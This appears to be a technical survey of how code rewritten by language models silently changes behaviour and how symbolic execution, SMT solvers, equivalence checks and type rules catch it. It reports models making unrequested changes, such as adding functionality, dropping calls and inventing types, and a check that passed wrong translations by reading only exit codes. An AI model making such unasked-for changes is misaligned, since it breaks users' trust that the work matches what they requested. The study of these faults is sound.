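# Catching behaviour changes in code rewritten by language models: static rules, symbolic execution and equivalence checking

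## What a rewritten program must preserve

Programmers now often give a large language model an existing function and ask for a cleaner version, a faster one, or a translation into another programming language. The result, called a *rewrite*, should behave like the original. Sometimes it compiles but computes something different, and a reviewer can easily miss the change because the code looks so orderly.

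Language models are asked to rewrite code for different purposes. Refactoring means restructuring code to improve its quality while keeping its behaviour. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) studied two common forms by asking models to make Python programs either more concise or faster, and to return the program unchanged if they could not do so safely. Models are also asked to optimise assembly, which is processor instructions in readable form. *sail-x86* (Ueyama and Shinagawa, 2026) gave a model short blocks of handwritten assembly from programs such as the video tool FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, and asked for versions with fewer instructions.

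The most common translation between programming languages at present is from C to Rust, whose compiler prevents many of the memory errors that cause security holes in C. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) counts 34 systems that use language models for this translation. Models also clean up the output of decompilers, tools that turn compiled machine code or bytecode back into source-like code. Compilation discards variable names and data types, so raw decompiler output is full of jumps and meaningless labels. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes the goal of the clean-up as making the code more usable without changing its meaning.

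In all of these jobs, the model may change the code's form but must not change its behaviour. A *hallucinated change* is an unrequested change of behaviour with no basis in the source. Liao, Nan and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" in this sense in *Augmenting Smart Contract Decompiler Output through Fine-grained Dependency Analysis*, which describes SmartHalo, their tool for cleaning up decompiled smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). *CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026) refers to "logical hallucinations", and *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns of code with flawless syntax that subtly alters what the binary did.

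A change in behaviour can look harmless. One FFmpeg routine multiplies two 8-bit values, divides by 255 and rounds down. Ueyama and Shinagawa's model proposed a well-known shortcut for dividing by 255 that rounds to the nearest whole number, although nobody had asked for different rounding. For the inputs 128 and 1, the original returns 0 and the rewrite returns 1. Dristi and Dwyer found altered behaviour in 19 to 35% of rewrites, depending on the model.

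### Observable behaviour, equivalence and refinement

A rewritten program must preserve the original's *observable behaviour*, which is the set of results that matter when the two versions are compared: return values, changed state, calls to other code, and errors. Variable names and intermediate values are not included. Running time usually isn't either, since optimisations are meant to make programs faster.

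The size of an edit to a program is a poor guide to how much it changes the program's behaviour. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set from nine small edits to Python programs. Renaming a variable, replacing `a > b` with `b < a`, and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop all preserve behaviour, even though the loop change can touch several lines. Replacing `a > b` with `a < b` changes only one character but alters what the program does.

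*Equivalence* means that both versions show the same observable behaviour on every permitted input. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, write this for two programs p and q and a set I of permitted inputs as

∀ s ∈ I: p(s) = q(s)

where p(s) is the output of p on the input s, with no value if p runs forever. The definition therefore covers termination too. On each permitted input, either both programs run forever or both stop with the same output. One input on which they disagree is a *counterexample*, and it settles the matter against the rewrite. Agreement on one input, or on a million, settles nothing about the rest.

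Equivalence is too strict a requirement for some pairs of languages. Certain operations in C, such as reading past the end of an array, have *undefined behaviour*, meaning the language standard places no requirement on what happens next, so a translation has no defined result to match. *Refinement* is a weaker requirement under which the rewrite must match the original wherever the original's behaviour is defined, and may do anything elsewhere.

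In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) say that a Rust translation refines its C original if every behaviour of the Rust program is also a behaviour of the C program. Undefined behaviour in the C counts as the set of all behaviours, so the Rust may do anything at that point. A Rust program that stops with an error where the C reads past an array is therefore a correct translation, but it would be a bug to replace a clean stop in the C with an out-of-bounds read in the Rust.

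### From two programs to one question

Written down, the comparison gives both versions the same input, restricts that input to the permitted ones, and asks whether any result can differ. With f for the reference program (the version that the rewrite has to match), g for the rewrite and P for the condition that an input is permitted, the question is:

Is there an x with P(x) and f(x) ≠ g(x)?

When two languages store data differently, the same input must be converted into the form each one uses. Kim and colleagues wrap each program in a small driver that receives an abstract value, such as a list of integers, and returns at once if the value is not permitted. Otherwise, the driver lays the value out in memory in the form its language needs, runs the function, and collects the return value and the final contents of any memory the function could reach through its arguments. Both drivers then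 translate their results back into abstract values so they can be compared.

Running code on individual inputs tests its behaviour only for those inputs. *Symbolic execution* covers many inputs at once by running the code with unknowns in place of input values. If two processor registers hold the unknowns x and y, an exclusive-or instruction on them yields the expression x ⊕ y, which is correct for all values of x and y. Where the code branches on an unknown, symbolic execution follows both branches and records a *path condition* for each, which states the inputs that lead the program down that path. A function's *symbolic summary* consists of all its path conditions, each with the results on that path.

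Take a function that subtracts 5 from large numbers, and a rewrite of it:

```
def original(x):
    if x > 100:
        return x - 5
    return x

def rewrite(x):
    if x >= 100:
        return x - 5
    return x
```

The original returns x − 5 if x > 100, and x if x ≤ 100. The rewrite returns x − 5 if x ≥ 100, and x if x < 100. Each version has two paths, and every input follows one path through each, so there are four combinations to check.

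| Path in the original | Path in the rewrite | Inputs that take both | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 100, returns x − 5 | x ≥ 100, returns x − 5 | x > 100 | the same |
| x > 100, returns x − 5 | x < 100, returns x | none | – |
| x ≤ 100, returns x | x ≥ 100, returns x − 5 | x = 100 | x against x − 5 |
| x ≤ 100, returns x | x < 100, returns x | x < 100 | the same |

The two versions can differ only in the third row, where the conditions are x ≤ 100, x ≥ 100 and x ≠ x − 5. The first two force x to be 100, which also satisfies the third. So x = 100 is a counterexample, where the original returns 100 and the rewrite returns 95. Both versions would pass a test suite that tries only 50 and 150.

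Nobody works through such tables by hand for real code. An *SMT solver* (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) looks for values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that there are none. SmartHalo hands the solver Z3 the formula

Φ = ¬(s ⇔ s′)

where s and s′ are the symbolic summaries of the two versions. In the example, with r for the returned value, s is "(x > 100 and r = x − 5) or (x ≤ 100 and r = x)", and s′ is the same statement with ≥ in place of > and < in place of ≤. Setting x = 100 and r = 100 makes s true and s′ false, which satisfies Φ. A solution is bad news for the rewrite. If the model corrects `>=` to `>`, Φ has no solution, and the solver's proof of that covers every integer x.

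### The reference may be wrong

The reference program is usually the original code, and original code has bugs. Hassnain compared published C-to-Rust translations with their C sources and found a text-buffer library where the Rust version behaved correctly and the C did not. Hassnain still counted the difference as a defect because the C was the reference. That seems the better policy, since other code may have come to depend on the bug, and someone who asked for a translation did not ask for an unannounced fix. A checker can still show the difference to a person, who may decide to keep the fix.

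Sometimes a project has two references for correct behaviour without anyone noticing. AdaTrans, one of the translation systems in the same study, repaired its Rust until it produced the expected outputs for each problem. For 7 of the 100 problems that Hassnain could build, the C program does not produce those outputs. No translation of those 7 programs can match both references, so developers have to choose one before checking the translation.

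Choosing a reference is harder for decompiled code, because the original source is usually gone and only the binary and the decompiler's output remain. SmartHalo compares its rewrites with the decompiler's output, which is convenient because both are in the same form. But decompilers make mistakes. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites work that flagged 4,515 of roughly 93,000 functions from the widely used decompiler Ghidra as wrongly decompiled, and concludes that Ghidra's output cannot serve as ground truth. A check against that output would accept a rewrite that copies a decompiler mistake and reject one that corrects it. The binary is the safer reference when it can be run or modelled.

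Even with the right reference program, a checker needs a description of what the program's instructions do, and that description can also be wrong. Ueyama and Shinagawa built theirs from Intel's processor manual and tested it against real processors. According to the manual's pseudocode, one shift instruction changed nothing when the shift count was zero, but the hardware clears the upper half of the register. Intel corrected the manual in June 2026.

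According to Intel, two instructions that search for a set bit leave their destination undefined when no bit is set. On the Intel and AMD processors tested, the destination keeps its old value. Linux relies on this behaviour and would not boot on a processor model that put zero there instead. A checker that followed Intel's text exactly could have approved a rewrite that breaks Linux.

### Which outputs and which inputs

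When a block of assembly finishes, every register holds a value, but later instructions never read most of these values. Requiring a rewrite to match all of them would rule out nearly every useful optimisation. Ueyama and Shinagawa therefore work out which registers and flags the following code may still read, and compare only those and memory. Of the 41 rewrites they refuted, 39 had deleted an instruction that adjusts the stack pointer, the register that marks where a program's temporary storage ends. The model removed the instruction because nothing later in the block reads the stack pointer, but the code after the block needs it. A check that didn't compare the stack pointer would have accepted those 39 rewrites.

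For whole programs, Hassnain compares printed output, exit code, error messages and written files. For libraries, the comparison covers the sequence of results and of calls back into the user's code. A check that omits any of these can miss a change in behaviour. One translation system tested a poker-odds program with a script that printed "failure" messages but still ended with the exit code for success. The system read only the exit code, so it accepted a wrong translation.

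A comparison can also be too strict. Two correct programs may round decimal numbers differently in the last digits, so Hassnain allowed a difference of about one part in a million for four of the systems. Hassnain also ignored the sequence of numbers from C's `rand()`, which the C standard does not specify. Differences that appeared only in error messages were recorded but not counted as defects.

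The permitted inputs must be defined just as carefully. Hassnain excludes inputs on which the C program has undefined behaviour, and inputs that break a condition stated in the function's name, comments or documentation. A C program counts as well-defined on an input only if it passes error detectors under two compilers and gives identical results at three levels of compiler optimisation and under both conventions for storing characters. Kim and colleagues let the user pick conditions from a list, such as an integer being nonzero or a string containing only digits.

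If the permitted set of inputs is too wide, the checker reports differences that no user will meet, and if it is too narrow, the checker misses real ones. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, a C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer, so for a string of 2³² + 3 characters it computes a length of 3 and processes only the first three. The Rust translation goes through the whole string and crashes. The difference is real, but it takes a string of more than four billion characters to trigger, and a rule that caps the length of permitted inputs would hide it. Whether that rule is reasonable depends on where the strings come from.

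### When the languages themselves differ

Integer overflow, where a sum or product is too large for the space reserved for it, is the standard example of a mismatch between C and Rust. C treats overflow differently for signed integers (which can be negative) and unsigned ones. Rust treats both alike, but the result depends on the build. According to the Rust documentation page *Behavior not considered unsafe*, overflow is a programmer's error. Builds with debug checks must *panic* (stop with an error), while other builds may either panic or wrap around, so that counting past the largest value starts again from the smallest.

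| Overflow in | C | Rust, debug build | Rust, usual release build |
|---|---|---|---|
| signed arithmetic | undefined behaviour | panics | wraps around |
| unsigned arithmetic | wraps around | panics | wraps around |

Under refinement, either Rust behaviour is acceptable in the signed row, because C leaves the result undefined. Translations go wrong in the unsigned row. C programmers use unsigned wrap-around on purpose, in checksums for example, but a plain `*` or `+` in Rust panics in a debug build on an input that the C handled. Hassnain found this fault in an unsigned multiplication. The translation has to use an explicit operation such as `wrapping_add`.

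A comparison has to specify whether the Rust program is a debug or release build, because integer overflow can behave differently in each. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports a known overflow vulnerability for which the translated program panics in debug mode and silently wraps in release mode. Rust defines both behaviours. *RustyDL* (2026), a system for proving properties of Rust programs, uses the debug behaviour. It splits the proof at each addition into a case where the sum fits and a case where the program panics, and a finished proof has to rule out the panic. In practice, the choice of build rarely changes whether the translation matches the C program. When Hassnain re-ran 88 crashes and wrong integer results in the other kind of build, 86 still differed from the C, and the remaining two were overflow panics.

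Panics raise the same issue outside arithmetic. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026) describes a tool that changes observable behaviour by replacing C's string copy with a Rust operation that panics on inputs the C code accepts. *&inator* (2026) presents a tool that infers Rust types for C programs, and its translations are expected to panic where the C code would dereference a null pointer. This panic is legitimate because the C code had no defined behaviour to preserve.

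It is less clear whether a rewrite must preserve what happens when memory runs out. C's `calloc` returns a null pointer that the program can test for, while Rust's usual `vec!` panics. Kim and colleagues count replacing `calloc` with `vec!` as strictly an incorrect translation, but say that someone who regards `vec!` as the natural Rust equivalent could tell the checker to assume that allocation never fails.

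### Why some comparisons have no answer

No method can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. For any program P that needs no input, we can write a program A that returns 0 immediately and a program B that runs P to its end and then returns 0. A and B are equivalent exactly when P stops, so such a method could decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The problem remains even if the definition of equivalence ignores termination. If B returns 1 instead, A and B give different answers exactly when P stops. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the impossibility to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

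This rules out a universal checker, but not one that works on many programs. Loop-free code on fixed-size integers can in principle always be checked, because it has a finite number of possible inputs, though that number may be far too large. A loop that branches on each bit of a 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ paths. One of the assembly rewrites that Ueyama and Shinagawa checked came from encryption code in Linux and multiplied two unknown 128-bit quantities. The solver ran out of time on it, even though it contains no loop.

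A practical checker therefore has three verdicts: *equivalent*, *different* and *unresolved*. It returns *unresolved* when it runs out of time or cannot decide. Ueyama and Shinagawa allowed 60 seconds for each symbolic execution and each call to the solver. They proved 714 of the 789 proposed rewrites equivalent and refuted 41 with counterexamples. Another 29 stayed unresolved, and 5 were not valid assembly.

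Here, "equivalent" means proven to behave the same on all permitted inputs, relative to the chosen outputs and the checker's account of the language. Testing cannot provide this proof because, as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out, passing tests shows identical behaviour only on the inputs tested. Dristi and Dwyer label a rewritten function equivalent if it agrees with the original on 2,000 generated inputs, which is reasonable for an experiment but a weaker claim than proof.

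When a checker reports that two versions of a program differ, it gives a counterexample, an input on which they supposedly behave differently. Anyone can run both versions on that input, and should, because the checker may be wrong. Ueyama and Shinagawa traced one counterexample to a bug in their symbolic execution tool; the two instruction sequences were equivalent. Running the programs does not catch every false alarm. Kim and colleagues run both programs on each counterexample before reporting it, but 23 of their 26 were still false alarms, because the compiled code they compare had given a definite result to operations that C leaves undefined.

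Checkers can thus make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is a rewrite that changes behaviour but passes the check, and a *false rejection* is one that preserves behaviour but fails. False acceptances are more dangerous because the faulty code reaches users marked as having passed. Hassnain found 86 defective translations that the translators' own checks had accepted, and in 81 of those cases the check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. An unresolved verdict can lead to either kind of error, depending on whether one keeps the rewrite. Discarding all 29 unresolved assembly rewrites loses at most 29 small improvements, while keeping them could put as many as 29 faults into code that already worked.

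## How language models change behaviour when they rewrite code, and how often

Most behaviour changes in rewritten code belong to one of eight kinds, some much easier to catch than others. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, such as a call with too many arguments. A test suite catches an error only if one of its inputs triggers the error. A reader who compares the two versions can in principle catch any error, but errors in clean, well-named code are easy to overlook.

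### Wrong values and altered conditions

In an error of *data flow*, the rewrite computes a result from the wrong variable. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, give an example from SK2Decompile, a language model that cleans up decompiled C code. The function converts an index into a position on a grid whose columns come in bands of six, except for a narrower band at the end. Simplified, the line for the horizontal position changed like this:

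```
x = 6 * band + rest % width;         // original
x = width * band + rest % width;     // rewrite
```

Here `width` is the width of the current band. It equals 6 in every band except the last, so the two lines give the same result everywhere else. For index 100 on a grid of 16 columns and 8 rows, the original returns x = 12 and the rewrite returns x = 8. A compiler accepts both lines, and the rewrite passes all ten of the function's tests because none of them reaches the last band. To notice the change, a reader would have to work out why the program needs two quantities that are nearly always 6.

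*Altered conditions* send the program down the wrong branch on some inputs. LLM4Decompile, another model for cleaning up decompiled code, changed a condition in the same function:

```
if (index / (height * 6) >= full_bands)     // original
if (index >= full_bands * height * 6)       // rewrite
```

The two conditions are algebraically equivalent for positive whole numbers, but the multiplication in the rewrite can overflow. With an index of 0, a width of 10¹⁰ and a height of 10⁹, the product is about 10¹⁹, which is too large for a 64-bit integer and wraps around to a negative number. The program then treats index 0 as part of the last band. This rewrite also passes all ten tests, and a reader who checks the algebra will probably approve it.

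Most changes to conditions are simpler, such as writing `>` instead of `>=` or forgetting a special case. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version of a Python package for network addresses that passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks. The three failures involved obscure rules about subnet masks, which a smaller test suite could easily have left out.

### Code that disappears or appears

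A model that tidies up code may *drop a statement or a call* that seems to do nothing:

```
def save(record):          # original
    validate(record)
    db.write(record)

def save(record):          # rewrite
    db.write(record)
```

The function `validate` returns no value and only stops the program if the record is bad, so the two versions behave identically on every good record. The rewrite compiles without errors and passes tests that save only good records. A line-by-line comparison of the two versions will show that the call to `validate` is missing, but someone who reads only the rewrite has no reason to suspect it.

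*Deleted state* is harder to see. State is data that outlasts a single call, such as a counter:

```
def next_id(self):         # original
    self.last += 1
    return self.last

def next_id(self):         # rewrite
    return self.last + 1
```

Both versions return the same number on the first call, but on the second call the original returns a new number and the rewrite repeats the old one. A test has to call the function twice to expose this, and many unit tests call a function only once. The rewrite is also shorter, so it looks like an improvement.

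*Removed parameters* are inputs that the model deletes from a function's signature, the line that lists what the function accepts and returns:

```
int init(char *name, float a3)     // original
int init(char *name)               // rewrite
```

Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *DecompileBench* that models removed parameters like `a3` because the function seemed not to use them, although callers still supplied them. A compiler rejects the mismatch if it compiles the function and its callers together. If they are in separately compiled files, the C compiler may not detect it, and the program can fail at run time. Tests of the function alone can also miss the problem if someone adapts them to the new signature.

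*Added functionality* is behaviour that nobody asked for:

```
def average(values):       # original
    return sum(values) / len(values)

def average(values):       # rewrite
    if not values:
        return 0
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

When the list is empty, the original code stops with an error, but the rewrite returns an average of 0. Any later code that relied on that error to detect missing data will now treat the 0 as a real average. The compiler accepts the extra check, and tests catch the change only if they cover the empty list. People reading the code will probably see the check as careful programming.

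### Names and types

*Inconsistent renaming* leaves a new name in one place and the old name in another. In most compiled languages the compiler rejects a name that refers to nothing. Python raises an error only when it runs the line in question, so a mistake in a rarely used branch can survive the tests. C can be lenient as well. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the model GPT-4o-mini renamed a call in a widely used library:

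```
xmlSAX2ErrMemory()            // before
handle_xml_memory_error()     // after
```

No function with the new name exists. The compiler printed only a warning because the test set-up compiled the code as a shared library, which may get missing functions from elsewhere. The program failed when it ran. The new name is more readable than the old one, so it would be more likely to reassure readers than alarm them.

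*Invented types* are common in rewrites of decompiled code. A decompiler may show a value as "the four bytes at position 40", and a model may turn this into a named field of an invented record:

```
*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)                         // decompiler
session->count                               // rewrite
struct session { char name[32]; int count; };
```

In this made-up record, `count` starts at position 32, so the rewrite reads the wrong four bytes. A complete definition compiles even if it is wrong, but the compiler would have rejected the code if the model had used the type without defining it, as GPT-4o did with `archive_t` in the tests by Gao and colleagues. A *contradictory type* treats the same value in incompatible ways, for example as a number in one line and a memory address in another. Compilers catch some of these, but C lets programmers override its type checks, and decompiled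 code does so constantly. Tests catch type errors fairly often, since a wrong memory position tends to give wrong results quickly. Readers rarely notice them unless they check the positions in the decompiler's output.

### How often refactoring changes behaviour

Dristi and Dwyer studied rewrites of 164 Python functions from the programming exercises in HumanEval, 100 from a similar collection called MBPP, and 100 complete programs from APPS, which contains harder problems. Six models each rewrote every program twice, once to simplify it and once to speed it up, producing 4,368 rewrites. They counted a rewrite as changing behaviour if its output differed from the original's on any generated input.

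The study excluded 830 rewrites that timed out or failed to compile. Of the remaining 3,538 rewrites, 933 (26%) changed behaviour. The rate was lowest for GPT-4o (19%), followed by Olmo-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder (both 22%), CodeLlama (26%), StarChat2 (34%) and Codestral (35%). Simplifying code and optimising it changed behaviour about equally often overall, but for GPT-4o on HumanEval the rate was 9% for simplification and 20% for optimisation.

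These models are old by now. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and CodeLlama in 2023. Only Olmo-3, a fairly small open model from November 2025, was recent when the study appeared. The percentages therefore shouldn't be read as error rates for the models of late 2026.

The finding about tests depends less on the models. Of the 933 rewrites that changed behaviour, 202 (22%) passed every test that came with the exercise. Those 202 were about 6% of all the rewrites that ran. More tests did not help much. APPS has 21 tests per problem on average and MBPP has three, yet the APPS tests missed 22.4% of the faults and the MBPP tests missed 21.7%. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests exercise the same paths through the program. *Kaizen* (2026) reports a similar problem in supercomputer programs that language models translated, where the developers' fixed tests missed errors that appeared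 only on certain inputs.

The error rate in everyday work could be higher or lower than 26%. The exercises are short and self-contained, and the rate was highest on the longer APPS programs (32%), which suggests that it would be higher in real codebases. But a rewrite counted as wrong if it behaved differently on even one unusual input, and some of those inputs might never occur in practice.

In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) studied 10,000 Java methods, each paired with its tests, from ten open-source projects. They counted a rewrite as correct if it compiled and passed its tests. In the median project, 81% of GPT-4o's rewrites met this standard, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 66% for StarCoder2, an open model from 2024. Adding examples of good refactorings to the prompt made no significant difference.

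To find out what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 summarise and group the failures, and one of them independently examined a sample of 300. The two sets of labels agreed well. The 300 failures fell into eight categories:

| Category | Typical fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood context or hallucination | unrelated changes, unnecessary methods | 24.3% |
| Incorrect or inconsistent renaming | references to names that no longer exist | 15.3% |
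| New functionality or variables | behaviour that the original lacked | 13.7% |
| Incomplete code | missing return statements | 11.3% |
| Syntax and structural errors | unmatched brackets | 9.7% |
| Unhandled edge cases | wrong results on unusual inputs | 9.0% |
| Improper types | mismatched types in assignments or signatures | 8.7% |
| Variables out of scope | variables used where they do not exist | 8.0% |

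Many of these faults are crude. Cordeiro and colleagues wrote a simple repair step that restores deleted imports, closes brackets and fixes obvious type mismatches without calling a model. It raised the overall pass rate of StarCoder2's rewrites from 68% to 80%. Sending the remaining failures back to the model up to ten times, with error messages and explanations, raised the pass rate to as much as 94%.

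The table includes only errors that the compiler or the tests caught. It counts an unhandled edge case only if a test covers it, so the true share of such errors is probably higher than 9%. The 94% has the same weakness, because the repair loop stops once the tests pass, and a rewrite with an error that the tests miss counts as correct from the start.

### Easier to compile, less faithful

Decompiled code can compile more often and yet be less accurate. Liu and colleagues collected 291 C functions from GitHub projects, compiled and decompiled them, and had several systems clean up the result. They ran each output and the original function on the same generated inputs and compared return values, written memory and global variables. In the table, Ghidra and the commercial tool Hex-Rays are conventional decompilers, and the other systems use language models to rewrite their output.

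| System | Starts from | Compiles | Matches the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | machine code | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra output | 90% | 62% |
| DeGPT-Qwen | Ghidra output | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | machine code | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays output | 80% | 71% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays output | 41% | 32% |

Nearly all of Ghidra's output that compiles also behaves like the original. LLM4Decompile produces more functions that compile, but almost a third of them behave differently from the original.

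Ghidra and language models handle missing information differently. When Ghidra cannot determine a type, it prints a placeholder such as `undefined4`, which means an unknown type of four bytes. Placeholders often prevent the code from compiling, and the error message then shows where information is missing. A model replaces the placeholder with an ordinary type, field or function name. This removes the error message, but the replacement is a guess because the binary does not contain the missing information. If the guess is wrong and the code still compiles, the compiler no longer flags the problem.

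Models also break functions that were already correct. After LLM4Decompile rewrote Ghidra's output, 77 functions that had matched the original no longer did, and 42 that had not matched now did. Liu and colleagues point to the training of LLM4Decompile and SK2Decompile, which did not check whether the code behaved like the original when run. LLM4Decompile was trained to predict the original source text piece by piece. Part of SK2Decompile's training gave no reward for output that failed to compile and a higher reward for output that kept the right placeholder names.

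Invented names are a useful warning sign of changed behaviour. On the GitHub functions, 53% of the compiled outputs with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without. Harder functions may lead to both more inventions and more errors, but the gap remained among functions of similar length. DeGPT-Qwen, which makes small edits and invents very little, stayed close to Ghidra's accuracy.

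The loss of accuracy matters most in security work, where analysts decompile programs to look for vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues also tested 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities. For 25 of them, LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed on the input that crashes the original. This never happened with Ghidra's own output. An analyst who tested one of those 25 versions would wrongly conclude that the program was safe.

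The usual tests miss some behaviour changes. Of the 12,133 outputs that passed every supplied test across three standard collections of functions, 4.9% still behaved differently on the generated inputs. Most of these returned a wrong result without crashing.

The same pattern appeared in older models, from 2024 or earlier. Gao and colleagues tested 23,400 functions from 130 real programs by putting each decompiled function back into its program and checking whether the program still took the same branches. Hex-Rays and GPT-4o-mini both produced code that compiled for 58% of functions, but 42% of all functions passed the branch check with Hex-Rays, compared with 25% with GPT-4o-mini and 35% with GPT-4o. These figures may overstate how often behaviour was preserved, since a function can return a wrong value without changing any branch.

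Code from a language model can compile more often without becoming less accurate. Kohli and colleagues gave the open model Gemma 4 one chance to correct its output after seeing the compiler's error messages. The share of functions that compiled and fitted their callers rose by about a third, and the share that also gave correct results rose by about a quarter. The messages led the model to fix real mistakes, but the code became less readable.

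Kohli and colleagues also show why compilation alone is a poor measure. Their main comparison covered eight systems and 500 C functions, compiled for nine kinds of processor at five levels of optimisation. With the best system, Agent4Decompile, 64% of the functions compiled and could be called, and 58% gave correct results. For SK2Decompile the figures were 53% and 33%. When they asked models to recover programs in C++ or Rust, between 80 and 88% of the results would have passed a check that compiles each function on its own, but could not be called because the model had got the signature wrong.

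### What is known about current models

The best evidence on recent frontier models comes from Wang, Meng and colleagues, who tested six models released between June and September 2026. The models worked as agents, so they could run code and revise their work. In each of 60 tasks, they had to speed up existing software without changing its behaviour. The software ranged from 18 to 48,000 lines of code, and half of the tasks also involved changing the programming language. Hidden checks compared return values, errors, printed output and exit codes with those of the original, and any mismatch counted as a failure.

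Over three attempts at each task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash preserved behaviour in 80% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each in 79%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 70%, Claude Fable 5 in 64% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57%. Overall, 28% of attempts failed. The pass rate was 86.5% when the code stayed in its original language, 65% when the models translated single modules into another language, and 33% when they translated whole packages.

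The 2026 results do not rule out progress since GPT-4o's 19%. The 2026 tasks are far harder than the short exercises that Dristi and Dwyer used, and the failures can include programs that do not build, which the earlier study left out. The newer study also runs fewer checks, typically 57 per task, so some passing rewrites may still contain errors. Nobody appears to have repeated the fuzzing experiment on current models, so a comparable rate exists only for the older ones.

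In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had three models from earlier in 2026 (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) refactor 450 Java files. They searched the results for suspicious changes but did not run the code. Depending on the model, between 6 and 14% of the rewritten files failed a check that public method signatures stayed the same. The models saw only one file at a time, so they couldn't tell which of these methods the rest of the program called. On a subset of 150 files, a plain request to refactor led to changed signatures in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the researchers' more structured procedure.

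Between 10 and 14% of the files also failed a check on conditions, though some of those changes may be harmless, since the same condition can be written in many ways. One result from Waseem and colleagues looks unreliable, because exactly 193 of the 450 files failed a check for lost assertions with each of the three models. The checking tool is more likely than the models to have caused this coincidence.

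For translation, *IRONPROOF* (2026) measures errors more strictly by using the solver Z3 to look for counterexamples instead of relying on tests. A language model translated 94 programs from COBOL, an old language still common in banking, into Python, and the solver found counterexamples for 30 of the translations (32%). *IRONPROOF* could not check another 24 because the solver ran out of time or the Python used features that the checker did not support. It counts these as failures too, which gives 57%, but only the 30 are confirmed errors.

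Some of the errors involved lost decimal places, and others involved COBOL's `GIVING` clause. `ADD A TO B GIVING C` stores the sum in C and leaves B unchanged, whereas `ADD A TO B` overwrites B. A translation that ignores the clause changes the wrong variable but is still valid Python.

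## Rejecting rewrites with type rules and other static checks

A *static check* examines code without running it. It needs no test inputs or solver and usually takes seconds or less, so it makes sense to run static checks before slower methods. Failing one is often reason enough to reject a rewrite. Most static checks don't compare the rewrite with the original, so passing them is weak evidence that its behaviour is unchanged.

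### Parsing and compiling

A *parser* turns the text of a program into a syntax tree, which records how statements and expressions fit together. If a bracket is missing, an ordinary parser reports an error and the rewrite fails. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) found that the most common cause of syntax errors was a model mixing explanations into its code, so it is worth removing those before parsing.

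A compiler also looks up every name and, in many languages, checks types. Compiling the rewrite with its callers catches removed parameters. In C, treating warnings as errors catches calls to undeclared functions.

Decompiled code often fails to compile even before a model rewrites it, so a compiler error doesn't show that the rewrite made the code worse. Checks on such code need a tolerant parser such as Tree-sitter, which marks the parts it cannot parse as errors and builds a tree for the rest. Liao and colleagues use it on decompiled smart contracts, then break the tree into simple instructions and trace where values flow, without compiling the code.

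A tolerant parser produces a tree for almost any text, so a checker has to count the error marks in both versions and reject a rewrite that adds new ones. Missing declarations leave some types unknown, and a type check that depends on an unknown type should return *unresolved*, not *failed*.

### How a type rule works

A *type rule* derives the type of an expression from the types of its parts. The basic statement, called a *judgment*, looks like this:

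π ⊢ e : θ

It means "in context π, expression e has type θ". The context is a list of what the checker already knows, such as the declared types of variables and functions. A rule has its premises above a line and its conclusion below, and if all the premises hold, so does the conclusion. The rule for calling a function with one argument is:

```
π ⊢ f : θ1 → θ2        π ⊢ e : θ1
----------------------------------
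         π ⊢ f(e) : θ2
```

If f takes a θ1 and returns a θ2, and e is a θ1, then f(e) is a θ2.

Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, has a built-in function `keccak256` that computes a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of some data. It takes a value of type `bytes` and returns a `bytes32`, a sequence of exactly 32 bytes. Decompilers often label the result `uint256`, an unsigned integer of the same size, and a model that cleans up their output can easily keep the mistake:

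```
uint256 key = keccak256(data);
```

The call rule gives the type of the right-hand side:

```
π ⊢ keccak256 : bytes → bytes32        π ⊢ data : bytes
--------------------------------------------------------
            π ⊢ keccak256(data) : bytes32
```

An assignment has its own rule. The value must either have the variable's type or have a type that the compiler converts automatically:

```
π ⊢ x : θ1     π ⊢ e : θ2     θ2 converts implicitly to θ1
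-----------------------------------------------------------
                    x = e is well-typed
```

Here θ1 is `uint256` and θ2 is `bytes32`. Solidity has no implicit conversion from one to the other, so the third premise fails and the checker rejects the line.

It would be easy to write this rule too strictly. Liao and colleagues, whose tool rejects model output that breaks type rules, state that `bytes32` "cannot be directly converted" into `uint256`. That is true only of implicit conversions. According to the Solidity documentation, a programmer may explicitly convert between integers and fixed-size byte sequences if both have the same size. The Solang documentation, for another Solidity compiler, gives the same rule. This line is therefore correct:

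```
uint256 key = uint256(keccak256(data));
```

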